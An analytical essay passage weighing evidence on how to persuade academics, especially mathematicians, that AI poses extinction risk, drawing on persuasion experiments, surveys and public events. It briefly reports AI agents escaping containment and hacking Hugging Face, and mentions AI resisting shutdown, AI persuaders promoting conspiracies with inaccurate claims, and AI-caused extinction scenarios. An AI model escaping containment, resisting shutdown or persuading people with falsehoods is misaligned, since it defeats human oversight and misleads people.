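Marius Hobbhahn's account is less systematic than either of these, but it comes closer to the mathematician's situation. Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, who had been raising AI safety with other academics for several years. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) puts the number of academics at between 100 and 200, depending on what counts as a conversation. The total includes talks, group meetings and chats beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction—questions welcome", so some of these exchanges were closer to broadcasting than to private conversation. Most of the listeners were doctoral students. Hobbhahn kept no tally of results.

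People were more open than Hobbhahn had expected. Even those who thought the idea sounded like science fiction usually let Hobbhahn explain it and asked questions. Like Gates's interviewees, they found deliberate misuse, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much easier to believe than unintended harm from an AI system.

Senior academics were quicker to dismiss the problem. Hobbhahn suggests this was because their status rests on their present field, they had less reason to listen to a student, and they had seen many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. This observation rests on only a handful of professors, and Gates's data don't support it. Researchers who accepted Gates's two arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities and to have more influential publication records, while age made little difference. Both accounts could be accurate, because a professor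 who thinks the subject is nonsense can dismiss a student at a poster but would probably never have answered Gates's email.

Hobbhahn found that doctoral students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer reviewed, but not blog posts. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns tested reading materials on 28 researchers, who also preferred technical pieces written by people in the field. The mathematician usually recommended a blogger's review of IABIED, which is close to the opposite of what these findings suggest. A blog post may not need the authority of a journal if a trusted colleague recommends it.

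The conversations rarely changed what people did, even when they agreed that the problem was serious and saw how they could help. Some looked for ways to describe their existing work as safety research, which Hobbhahn admits to doing too. People had practical reasons not to change, since doctoral students need publications and knew that moving into a small and slightly disreputable field could end their careers. Hobbhahn could help most by suggesting a safety topic close to what they already did. Hobbhahn does know of people who entered the field because of these conversations, but does not say how many.

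Academics outside computer science may have fewer such options. One commenter had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members, mainly in the behavioural and biological sciences. The brighter ones were often excited to hear that AI should be aligned with human values, which many of them study. When they asked whether AI safety researchers would want to work with them, the commenter had to answer "Probably not". The mathematician's colleagues got a similar answer when they asked what they should do now.

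Hobbhahn also thought the conversations had become much easier over about three years, partly because better AI had made the danger easier to picture. Hobbhahn's other explanations included more practice, the higher standing of a doctoral student and perhaps lower standards for a good conversation.

### Whether to open with extinction

Hobbhahn's firmest advice was to leave extinction out of the opening. People were less likely to take the problem seriously when Hobbhahn presented existential risk as the reason to care about it. Some suspected Hobbhahn of trying to win the argument with a stake so large that any tiny probability would seem to matter, and others thought Hobbhahn wanted attention. Hobbhahn sympathised, having felt the same about people who say that nuclear power stations or fertiliser will end civilisation without explaining how. It worked better to begin with a technical problem,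 such as nobody being able to see why a neural network does what it does. Hobbhahn could then ask listeners to imagine a far more powerful system that nobody understood. Eventually Hobbhahn mostly stopped mentioning extinction unless someone asked.

Hobbhahn at first tried to persuade people to work on AI safety. Nearly every conversation felt like a failure, because few people reorganise their lives after one talk, and it was hard to take criticism well while defending a conclusion. Hobbhahn then switched to explaining why some people worry and letting listeners decide for themselves, an approach Hobbhahn sums up as "Explain don't convince". Hobbhahn writes that a person who meets a new idea from someone determined to convince them may feel as if a missionary has come to the door.

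Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, gives nearly the opposite advice in *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat from AI*. Samin tells readers to be honest about what they believe and why, and not to hedge. If they think it's insane that companies are racing towards superintelligence, they should say so, even if they don't understand the technology and are relying on experts. The argument is partly strategic. AI companies can afford to produce many more misleading arguments than their critics can, so Samin thinks the critics' only advantage is that they are right.

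Much of the guide is about listening, however. Samin advises readers to work out what the other person doesn't know, answer the question they actually asked, and tell them only what they want to learn then. If a persuader keeps repeating a point, something has gone wrong. Most of this matches Hobbhahn's advice. *Talking to friends and the public*, an advice page from the campaign group ControlAI, also recommends starting from concerns the listener already has, and warns against sounding like someone who has read too much science fiction. The disagreement is only over whether a persuader who thinks AI may kill everyone should volunteer that belief or wait until someone asks.

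Samin refers readers to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay by IABIED co-author Nate Soares that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published shortly before the book came out. Soares argues that if a speaker treats the fear of extinction as embarrassing, the listener will too, and that watered-down proposals can arouse suspicion. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a failed Californian bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports, to be more explicit about extinction. He points out that people who truly expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. One of the drafters concluded instead that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concedes that each of them read the same events as support for what they already thought.

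The evidence on both sides is thin. Hobbhahn had many conversations with the right sort of audience and tried both openings over several years, but did not choose the opening at random or record the outcomes. The extinction openings may also have come mostly from the early years, when Hobbhahn was less practised and AI was less impressive. If so, those other improvements would explain some of the apparent benefit of changing the opening.

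Samin's evidence is personal experience with a wide range of people, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. The only numbers are for a chatbot that makes the same arguments. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) reports 24 ratings of the chatbot, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". One person who gave a zero said they had already been convinced. The ratings come from people who chose to use the chatbot and then rate it, and they don't compare an open statement of the extinction claim with a softer one.

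Soares cites the responses to advance copies of IABIED, which states its claim as bluntly as possible. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive because they had no obvious reason to flatter the authors. But most elected officials declined to comment, and so did most people who work in AI, the audience closest to Hobbhahn's. Blunt language may suit a retired general better than a doctoral student in machine learning, who still has to work in the field.

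How well a blunt opening works also depends on the year. Soares's friend who helped draft SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but noted that bluntness working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023. Hobbhahn's advice dates from 2022, when the best-known language model was GPT-3 and a claim about extinction could sound like fiction. The mathematician's open statements of the extinction claim also got a much better reception in 2026 than in 2025.

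Researchers can also receive Hobbhahn's approach warmly without changing their minds about existential risk. A researcher may agree that neural networks are hard to understand, which almost nobody disputes, and still think that talk of extinction is absurd. When a commenter asked whether people came to accept a non-negligible existential risk, Hobbhahn answered, "Probably not in the first conversation", although several had found it more plausible over time. This hardly matters if the persuader wants more people to study neural networks. But someone who wants a mathematician to turn down a job at a frontier lab has to explain at some point why the job is dangerous, because a technical problem on its own sounds like a reason to take the job and fix it. On balance, it seems safer to open with a technical problem when talking to a sceptical stranger, and better to state the risk plainly to a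 colleague the persuader will see again soon.

### What a stranger can do without prior trust

Gates's interviews and Arkose's calls show that conversations can work without existing rapport, so the mathematician's suspicion that rapport was the only reason they worked can't be entirely right. Gates's interviewees had never met Gates, who was no expert in their field, and about half of those who replied later reported a lasting effect. Arkose's callers got people who had known nothing about AI safety to discuss moving into it, usually in under an hour.

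Strangers had difficulty getting researchers to talk to them. At Arkose's response rate, it took more than forty emails to get one reply, and Gates had to pay people as well. A colleague can skip all this by sitting down at the same table. Much of what the mathematician attributes to rapport may come from starting with a willing listener. The strangers' results come entirely from the few who were willing to talk, and those who didn't reply might have been much harder to persuade.

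Friendship may still matter once the conversation has begun. When interviewees seemed frustrated, Gates tended to drop questions that might annoy them further, whereas the mathematician could keep returning to extinction with friends. Colleagues also have more than one chance to talk, and Hobbhahn saw people warm to the idea of existential risk over time. Nearly everyone Arkose called had only one conversation, followed by at most some emails. None of the three records includes how many people ended up with a p(doom) above 5 per cent, so we can't tell whether friends are more persuasive than strangers by the mathematician's own measure.

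After close friends, the mathematician would have to approach people with whom they have only a slight connection. Soares's experience with such people is encouraging. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey brought few replies, but Soares had far more success with people the authors could reach through a very distant link, such as a friend who had grown up with an economist's son. Almost all of them took the subject seriously, and most endorsed the book. The comparison is unfair because Obama gets more mail than most economists, and Soares was working from memory after a table of attempts "devolved into chaos". But if such a faint connection is enough to get a hearing, the mathematician might reach two hundred people through twenty convinced colleagues who were each willing to introduce ten others, instead of needing two hundred close friends.

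## Controlled experiments on conversation and text

Neither Gates nor Arkose had a comparison group, so their records can't show whether an article would have done as well as a conversation. Social scientists have compared the two in experiments that randomly assign people to a conversation, a text or a chat about something irrelevant, and then compare the groups' opinions. The most informative experiments concern prejudice, conspiracy theories and everyday politics. A randomised trial on existential risk may not exist yet, although campaigners already have a chatbot that could be used in one.

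Conversation might persuade better than text for at least four reasons, and each predicts something different:

- **Trust in the speaker.** A friend should persuade better than a stranger, and people should resist anyone who they know is trying to change their minds.
- **Replies that fit the listener's own objections.** A letter that answers those objections should do nearly as well as a talk, and a general essay should do worse.
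- **Sustained attention.** People hear a friend out but abandon an essay after a page, so the advantage of conversation should shrink when an experimenter pays readers to finish the text.
- **Freedom to change one's mind unobserved.** People should move most when nobody they know is watching, and least when the exchange feels like a contest.

### Ten minutes on the doorstep

In a trial published in 2016, 56 canvassers knocked on doors in Miami, where the county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination and two LGBT organisations feared a backlash. The canvassers were assigned to talk about transgender people with a random half of the households on their list, and about recycling with the rest. In all, 501 people came to the door.

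The method is called deep canvassing. The canvassers asked voters what they thought of the law, showed them a video with arguments from both sides, and asked about a time when other people had judged them for being different. They then encouraged voters to relate their own experience to a transgender person's. The conversation took about ten minutes. Compared with the recycling group, these voters became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a standard survey scale. Americans' average feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by less than that between 1998 and 2012. The difference lasted for at least three months. Beginners did as well as experienced canvassers, and transgender canvassers had similar results to those who were not transgender.

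This is good evidence that a stranger can change someone's attitude in one short talk. It doesn't show which part of the talk mattered, because every voter in the treatment group received all the parts. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), by the political scientists who ran the trial, studies the method with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven American locations. It argues that the lasting change comes from exchanging stories without judging the other person. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) distinguishes several ways of using stories, and its evidence favours "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

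Existential risk has no obvious equivalent to these personal stories, since nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. A mathematician could tell a colleague how they came to worry about AI, but that story is evidence about the mathematician's state of mind, unlike a transgender person's story, which bears directly on what the voter has misjudged. The non-judgmental part of the method transfers more easily, and resembles the "unconditional positive regard" that the mathematician with the twenty colleagues tried to show.

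Most doorstep conversations achieve much less. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments and found that contact from political campaigns had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. So talking to someone in person does not guarantee any effect, at least in a general election, when the listener has probably heard the arguments already.

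Even when the average effect is zero, some people may be open to persuasion. The canvassing organisation Working America ran small experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters were responding, then concentrated on similar voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition, according to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). A mathematician who starts with close friends is also relying on intuition about who will listen, and may be overlooking more receptive colleagues.

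### Arguing with believers in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs are more like beliefs about AI risk than prejudice is, because they are claims about how the world works. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

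Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. On average, belief fell by about a fifth of its original level. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again two months later, their belief had not risen back toward that level.

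The journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to this paper in 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the paper described, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, which reduced the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 but left the fall in belief at about 20 per cent. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the effect in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

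The method also works on other beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied it to some of the oldest conspiracy theories, and Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that it works on theories that are still emerging. However, the original estimates of the effect were probably high. They were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the average across nine such trials is 0.45.

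The same researchers have since tested which ingredient matters by removing one at a time. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with believers in conspiracy theories, 1,290 in the first and 903 in the second.

| Experiment | What participants got | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | Dialogue with an AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
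| 1 | Dialogue about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Dialogue presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Dialogue after a warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Dialogue with an AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| 2 | One message written for that person, with no dialogue | 11.8 |
| 2 | Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

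Only removing evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. Without them, the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and its effect fell by about two-thirds. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so it can't rule out that a warning or a friendlier tone has a small effect.

The second experiment compares conversation with text most directly. Some participants described their belief and their reasons, and the AI replied with a single message. After subtracting the small fall in the control group, the message had about 79 per cent of the effect of the full dialogue, with a plausible range from 58 per cent to slightly over 100 per cent. A single written message could therefore achieve most of what the conversation did, provided the writer knew what the reader thought.

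### How much dialogue adds to text

A writer can't answer each reader's objections in an essay, so the more relevant comparison for public writing is between conversation and a message that is the same for everyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Most participants discussed an issue for an average of nine minutes with an AI that argued for one side, while some read a 200-word argument by the same AI. On a 100-point scale, conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than the text did. For the larger model GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52 per cent).

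Dialogue was more persuasive, but the text still had 66 to 71 per cent of its effect. Part of the gap may come from length, because a nine-minute conversation can include far more arguments than a 200-word text. A fairer test would give readers everything the AI says in a typical conversation. An earlier experiment on genetically modified food came close to this, and found that a chatbot did no better than a list of the arguments it used.

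The GPT-4.5 figures allow a rough estimate of how many readers an essay needs to match a given number of conversations. Dialogue moved people by 10.5 points in total, so the text must have moved them by about 6.9. If a mathematician's conversations worked as well as the AI's, twenty of them would produce a combined shift of 210 points, the same as an essay with about 30 readers. The two hundred conversations that the mathematician considered having next would match an essay with about 300 readers, which is 7 per cent of the number of people who signed the Leiden Declaration.

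The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that people will read the essay. Participants in the experiment were paid to read 200 words. If only one in ten people who open an essay reads it properly, 3,000 people have to open it, including mathematicians who don't already agree. That would be difficult for an essay on extinction, but a well-known mathematician could probably manage it.

Adding up points also treats ten people who each move by 1 point as equal to one person who moves by 10, which makes little sense if the aim is to get someone to turn down a job. But counting the people who change sides gives a similar answer. In the *Just the Facts* experiment, 23 per cent of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after a dialogue, compared with 17 per cent after one tailored message and 1.5 per cent in the control group. By that measure, twenty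 dialogues have about the same effect as 28 tailored messages, and writing 28 thoughtful emails to colleagues could take less time than having twenty long talks.

Human persuaders are also weaker than AI in this kind of exchange, so the calculation overstates how persuasive a mathematician would be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people argue for British policies in typed conversations with strangers. AI shifted opinions more than any group of humans did. Members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, shifted them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation.

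Comparing this with the 2025 study is risky because the issues and participants differed. If the comparison holds, a debating champion in conversation was only slightly more persuasive than 200 words from GPT-4.5, and an ordinary person was less persuasive. Most mathematicians who want to convince a colleague should probably assume they are closer to the ordinary person, and give the colleague something good to read as well.

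### How long the effect lasts

Estimates of how quickly the effects fade vary widely. The fall in conspiracy beliefs persisted for two months, and the change after deep canvassing persisted for three months. On British political issues, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants in the contest between AI and human persuaders for their opinions again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's from 12.9 to 1.9. Changes of opinion on everyday politics may fade faster than changes of opinion on conspiracies because people keep hearing the other side. The same could happen to a mathematician who returns to a department where nobody else worries about AI.

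### What makes a conversation persuasive

Containing a lot of relevant information is the best-supported explanation for why conversations persuade, though it was not among the four candidates. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI different strategies. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing made it less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

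The 2026 contest supports the same conclusion. AI wrote almost 300 words per reply, while debaters wrote about 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it averaged 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. People who relied on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

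This seems to contradict the success of door-to-door deep canvassing. One explanation is that feelings about a group of people respond to stories, while opinions about a policy or a conspiracy respond to evidence. Another is that a machine can't tell a true story about its own life. Whichever is right, p(doom) is a probability estimate, so the experiments on evidence look like the better guide to changing it.

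Persuasive information doesn't have to be true. In the 2026 contest, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners could rarely tell them apart. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but it was much worse at promoting conspiracies when told to say only accurate things. So twenty mathematicians changing their minds after a conversation is very weak evidence that they were right to. Someone equally fluent who thought the risk was negligible might have moved them the other way.

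**Trust** makes a modest difference. In three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by nearly 11 points relative to the control group. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the effect also appears when people think the AI is human, so it doesn't depend on deference to a machine. The evidence on whether suspicion protects people from persuasion is mixed. Warning believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds had no clear effect, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning offered some protection. None of these experiments tested trust between friends. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked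 to, and that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders the listener already knows and trusts.

**Replies that fit the listener's objections** seem to matter more, since a single tailored message did so well. But knowing the listener's background helps little. In the 2025 experiments, giving the AI personal information or the participant's initial opinion and reasons added less than half a point on average. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested AI dialogues on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Dialogues that addressed each person's claims worked better than telling them they were wrong, and it made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its arguments to their information or to their values. So knowing a colleague's character as a friend may be less useful than answering their objection well.

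The clearest evidence for the role of **sustained attention** comes from a study of persuasion without it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, when the subject came up naturally. It did this only in passing and at most once per session. Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about basic income at the end of the study moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

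Many participants in the passing-mention group never saw the argument. But the estimated effect on those who did was only 0.068 standard deviations, so how rarely the argument came up explains only part of the difference. People in that group also thought the chatbot was more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A mathematician who drops occasional dark remarks about AI into conversations about teaching could likewise get a reputation for being odd without convincing anyone, so it is probably better to have one proper conversation.

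The effect of **freedom to change one's mind unobserved** remains largely untested. Presenting the exchange as a debate did no detectable harm, which counts against the idea that people hold their views more firmly whenever they feel challenged. But participants in all of these experiments answered in a survey that no colleague or friend would see. Since everyone had this freedom, comparing the groups can't reveal its effect. Mathematicians may be freest when they read alone, and they are less free when they talk to a friend, who is watching and hopes for a particular answer.

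### What carries over to mathematicians

Most participants were ordinary adults, many of them paid to take part online. Mathematicians look for gaps in arguments for a living, so they are unlikely to respond to sheer volume in the same way. Thirty-seven claims, several of them wrong, might impress a member of the public but permanently put off a number theorist. Education made no clear difference to the effect on conspiracy beliefs, but few people in those samples had a mathematician's training.

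*Just the Facts* reports that people who had already heard arguments against their conspiracy theory, and found them weak, were persuaded less than others. The difference was modest, and the evidence for it is not strong. The result may matter more for an expert audience. If it holds for AI risk, a clumsy first conversation is worse than none, because it gives the colleague a bad version of the argument to remember.

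AI risk is also harder to argue about with facts. An AI can answer the claim that jet fuel cannot melt steel by looking up how steel behaves when heated, but nobody can look up whether a future AI system will resist being switched off. The persuader has to rely on reasoning, expert opinion and experiments with present-day models, and a well-informed sceptic can dispute how far any of these apply. Effects on views of AI risk could therefore be smaller than those on belief in conspiracy theories. But many mathematicians have never thought much about extinction, and people without a settled view are easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might persuade as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. For a mathematician, that means reading up on the standard objections beforehand.

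Changing what a colleague does is harder still. In a separate experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Both raised donations on the day, AI by three times as much, but neither had a detectable effect on a new decision roughly four and a half months later. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that conversations full of information are less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions. Turning down a job at a frontier lab is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up part of a £1 bonus, so a shift in p(doom) is a poor basis for predicting it.

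If strangers and machines can persuade people this well, friendship is probably not what makes an argument convincing. It may mainly help to start the conversation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should come up easily, yet their chatbot found an opening in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Extinction is more awkward to raise, and Arkose found that strangers struggle even to get a reply. A friend can simply bring it up or say "please read this", which may be the easiest way to get someone who would have ignored an essay to become one of the 30 readers it needs.

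## What public writing and events have achieved

The experimenters paid people to read 200 words, whereas people who write essays or give talks about extinction have to attract an unpaid audience, and those who come often agree already. The best-documented attempt so far, a public event about IABIED at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, had both problems.

### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people value. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

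Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience anonymously just before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent.

The average answer rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because those figures are midpoints of ranges, and the median moved up by a single range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

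| How much people had heard about the risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers moved most, and nobody who claimed expert knowledge moved up. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The wider pattern is more reliable, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just found the talk eye-opening may have been more willing to say they had known little, which would produce some of the pattern by itself.

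The audience's answers before Soares spoke show clear self-selection. Their median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with a median of 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. About 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. After the event, 96 per cent of the audience agreed, an increase of only two or three people, so that figure mostly reflects who chose to attend.

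The survey had no comparison group, but this matters less here than it did for the mathematician's twenty colleagues. Only about an hour passed between the two surveys, so news about AI can't explain the change. If people had been answering carelessly, about as many estimates would have gone down as up. It is harder to rule out that people were responding to the occasion. They had just listened to a confident speaker for an hour, and most could probably guess which answers he hoped for when they saw the same questions again. One way to test this would have been to have an equally good speaker argue to a second audience that the risk is small. If that audience's estimates had dropped by 6 points, the most likely explanation would be that audiences move towards the view of whoever is speaking.

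Nobody surveyed the Harvard audience again later, either, so the changes in opinion may not have lasted. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the effect of the human arguments had almost disappeared when researchers checked five to ten months afterwards. About 180 people attended the Harvard event, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. Some may have left early because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33 to 22 per cent.

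The Harvard talk had little room to succeed by the mathematician's own measure, a p(doom) above 5 per cent, because at least 57 per cent of the audience were already at 40 per cent or higher. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and only 16 had heard little or nothing about the subject. The talk seems to have worked best on the kind of person who was rare in this audience. Arkose's cold emails did better at finding newcomers, who made up nearly half of the people they brought in.

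### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had found it hard to convince friends and family that catastrophe from AI was more than science fiction. Wilson therefore ran a pilot study to see which arguments work. It gave 100 Americans one of four short texts at random:

- a summary of what worried experts think;
- an explanation of why AI systems might take their goals literally and seek resources to achieve them;
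- an analogy about superintelligence, which Wilson based on an example by Ajeya Cotra;
- a story in which people gradually lose control.

Readers spent about three minutes on the text. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 21 per cent said "much more". Of the 25 people who read the analogy, 13 (52 per cent) said they had become moderately or much more concerned.

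These figures are weaker than Harvard's because Wilson asked people only how the text had affected them. People who have just read a warning know the expected answer when asked whether it worried them. Nobody in the study read an unrelated text, so there is no way to tell how many people would have said yes out of politeness. Politeness was a real possibility, since 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives. In the acknowledgements, Wilson thanks them for months of listening and allows that some were "just too polite to tell me to stop".

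Wilson also misreads the study's effect size of 0.228 for concern, conventionally "medium", as confirmation that the texts changed people's minds. This measure, Cohen's *f*, shows how much average scores differed between the four texts, relative to the spread among people who read the same text. It would be zero whether all four texts had frightened readers equally or none had frightened anyone.

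The study was designed to compare the texts, but the comparison was inconclusive. The story about gradual loss of control scored highest for added concern, at 1.88, and the explanation of literal goals and resource-seeking scored lowest, at 1.24. Differences as large as those among the four texts would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Still, the mathematician, who wanted an introduction built on orthogonality and instrumental convergence, has some reason to hesitate, because the text closest to that scored lowest. Levine's account of institutions slipping out of human control is much closer to the story that scored highest.

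Mathematicians may react differently from the American public. The machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's 2022 test preferred technical pieces, and a story about the slow decline of human influence might seem vague to a topologist. Somebody could test this cheaply. Wilson recruited 80 strangers for $125.71, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, a campaigner could pay more than 600 people to read something for the price of one Arkose call, though few professors would accept so little.

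### How far the warnings travel

IABIED has brought its argument to several universities. A month before the Harvard event, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), who writes a widely read blog, announced that he would host Soares at the University of Texas at Austin for a talk and questions, open to anyone in the area.

The book has also reached people who build AI. In the blog post *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk*, the founder of an AI lab called Lossfunk recalls having been unsure whether AI could threaten humanity at all. After finishing the book, the founder considered the probability "definitely non-zero" but could not put a number on it. That is a modest change, since one in a million is also non-zero, and it would not count as a success by the 5 per cent standard. It is also the account of a single reader, who called the book excellent. But a book can reach people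 who run AI labs, and most people who worry about AI have no friend in that position to talk to.

The public warning that reached the most people in 2026 was a post on X about AI's threat to humanity by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. He posted it in September and went on a media tour the same day. Leading news organisations covered the warning, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take it seriously. Fortune (2026) offers several theories about why it spread further than earlier warnings. OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue. People were also increasingly worried about jobs and data centres' energy use, and Coxon spoke with unusual confidence.

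If the first theory is right, public writing depends on events as much as private persuasion does. The mathematician's conversations went better after AI had begun proving theorems, and Coxon's post may have done well because the agents had just shown people what it was about. But a post can reach millions of people without persuading most of them. Headlines only measure attention, and nobody seems to have surveyed Crow's followers about their p(doom).

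### Mathematicians writing for mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman was writing about extinction well before he won the Fields Medal and moved to OpenAI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), written with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and a friend from maths camp, describes how AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all people. It classifies the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. Each scenario goes in the first category that fits, so every possible case belongs to exactly one category.

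In their scenario where nobody intends harm, robots gain legal rights, take over almost all work, and soon trade mainly with one another. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve because they no longer have the money to buy food or the votes to object. In the scenario about states, governments programme fleets of drones to strike back automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. One automatic reprisal sets off another, and leaders who try to stop the process look weak to their own voters.

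Critch and Tsimerman give three reasons for publishing such stories. First, people who hear that AI could cause extinction often reply "But how?", and a policy debate stalls if nobody has an answer ready. Second, governments and other large institutions need some public support before they can act. Third, everyone in a room might privately find the scenarios plausible, yet it can still seem "fantastical or aberrant" to be the person who raises them. A published paper gets that awkward moment over with and helps to create common knowledge, which they think prevention requires.

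That last point applies well to a mathematics department, where a person can now mention a paper with a Fields medallist's name on it instead of admitting to a private fear. The paper is weaker as an argument about risk. Its classification would be complete even if none of the five things could ever happen. The stories describe how they could happen, but not how likely they are, and each extra detail makes a story easier to picture but that exact sequence less probable, which mathematicians are trained to notice. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out solutions on purpose, because solutions raise political questions about who should hold power, so a colleague who finishes the paper won't find any suggestions for what to do.

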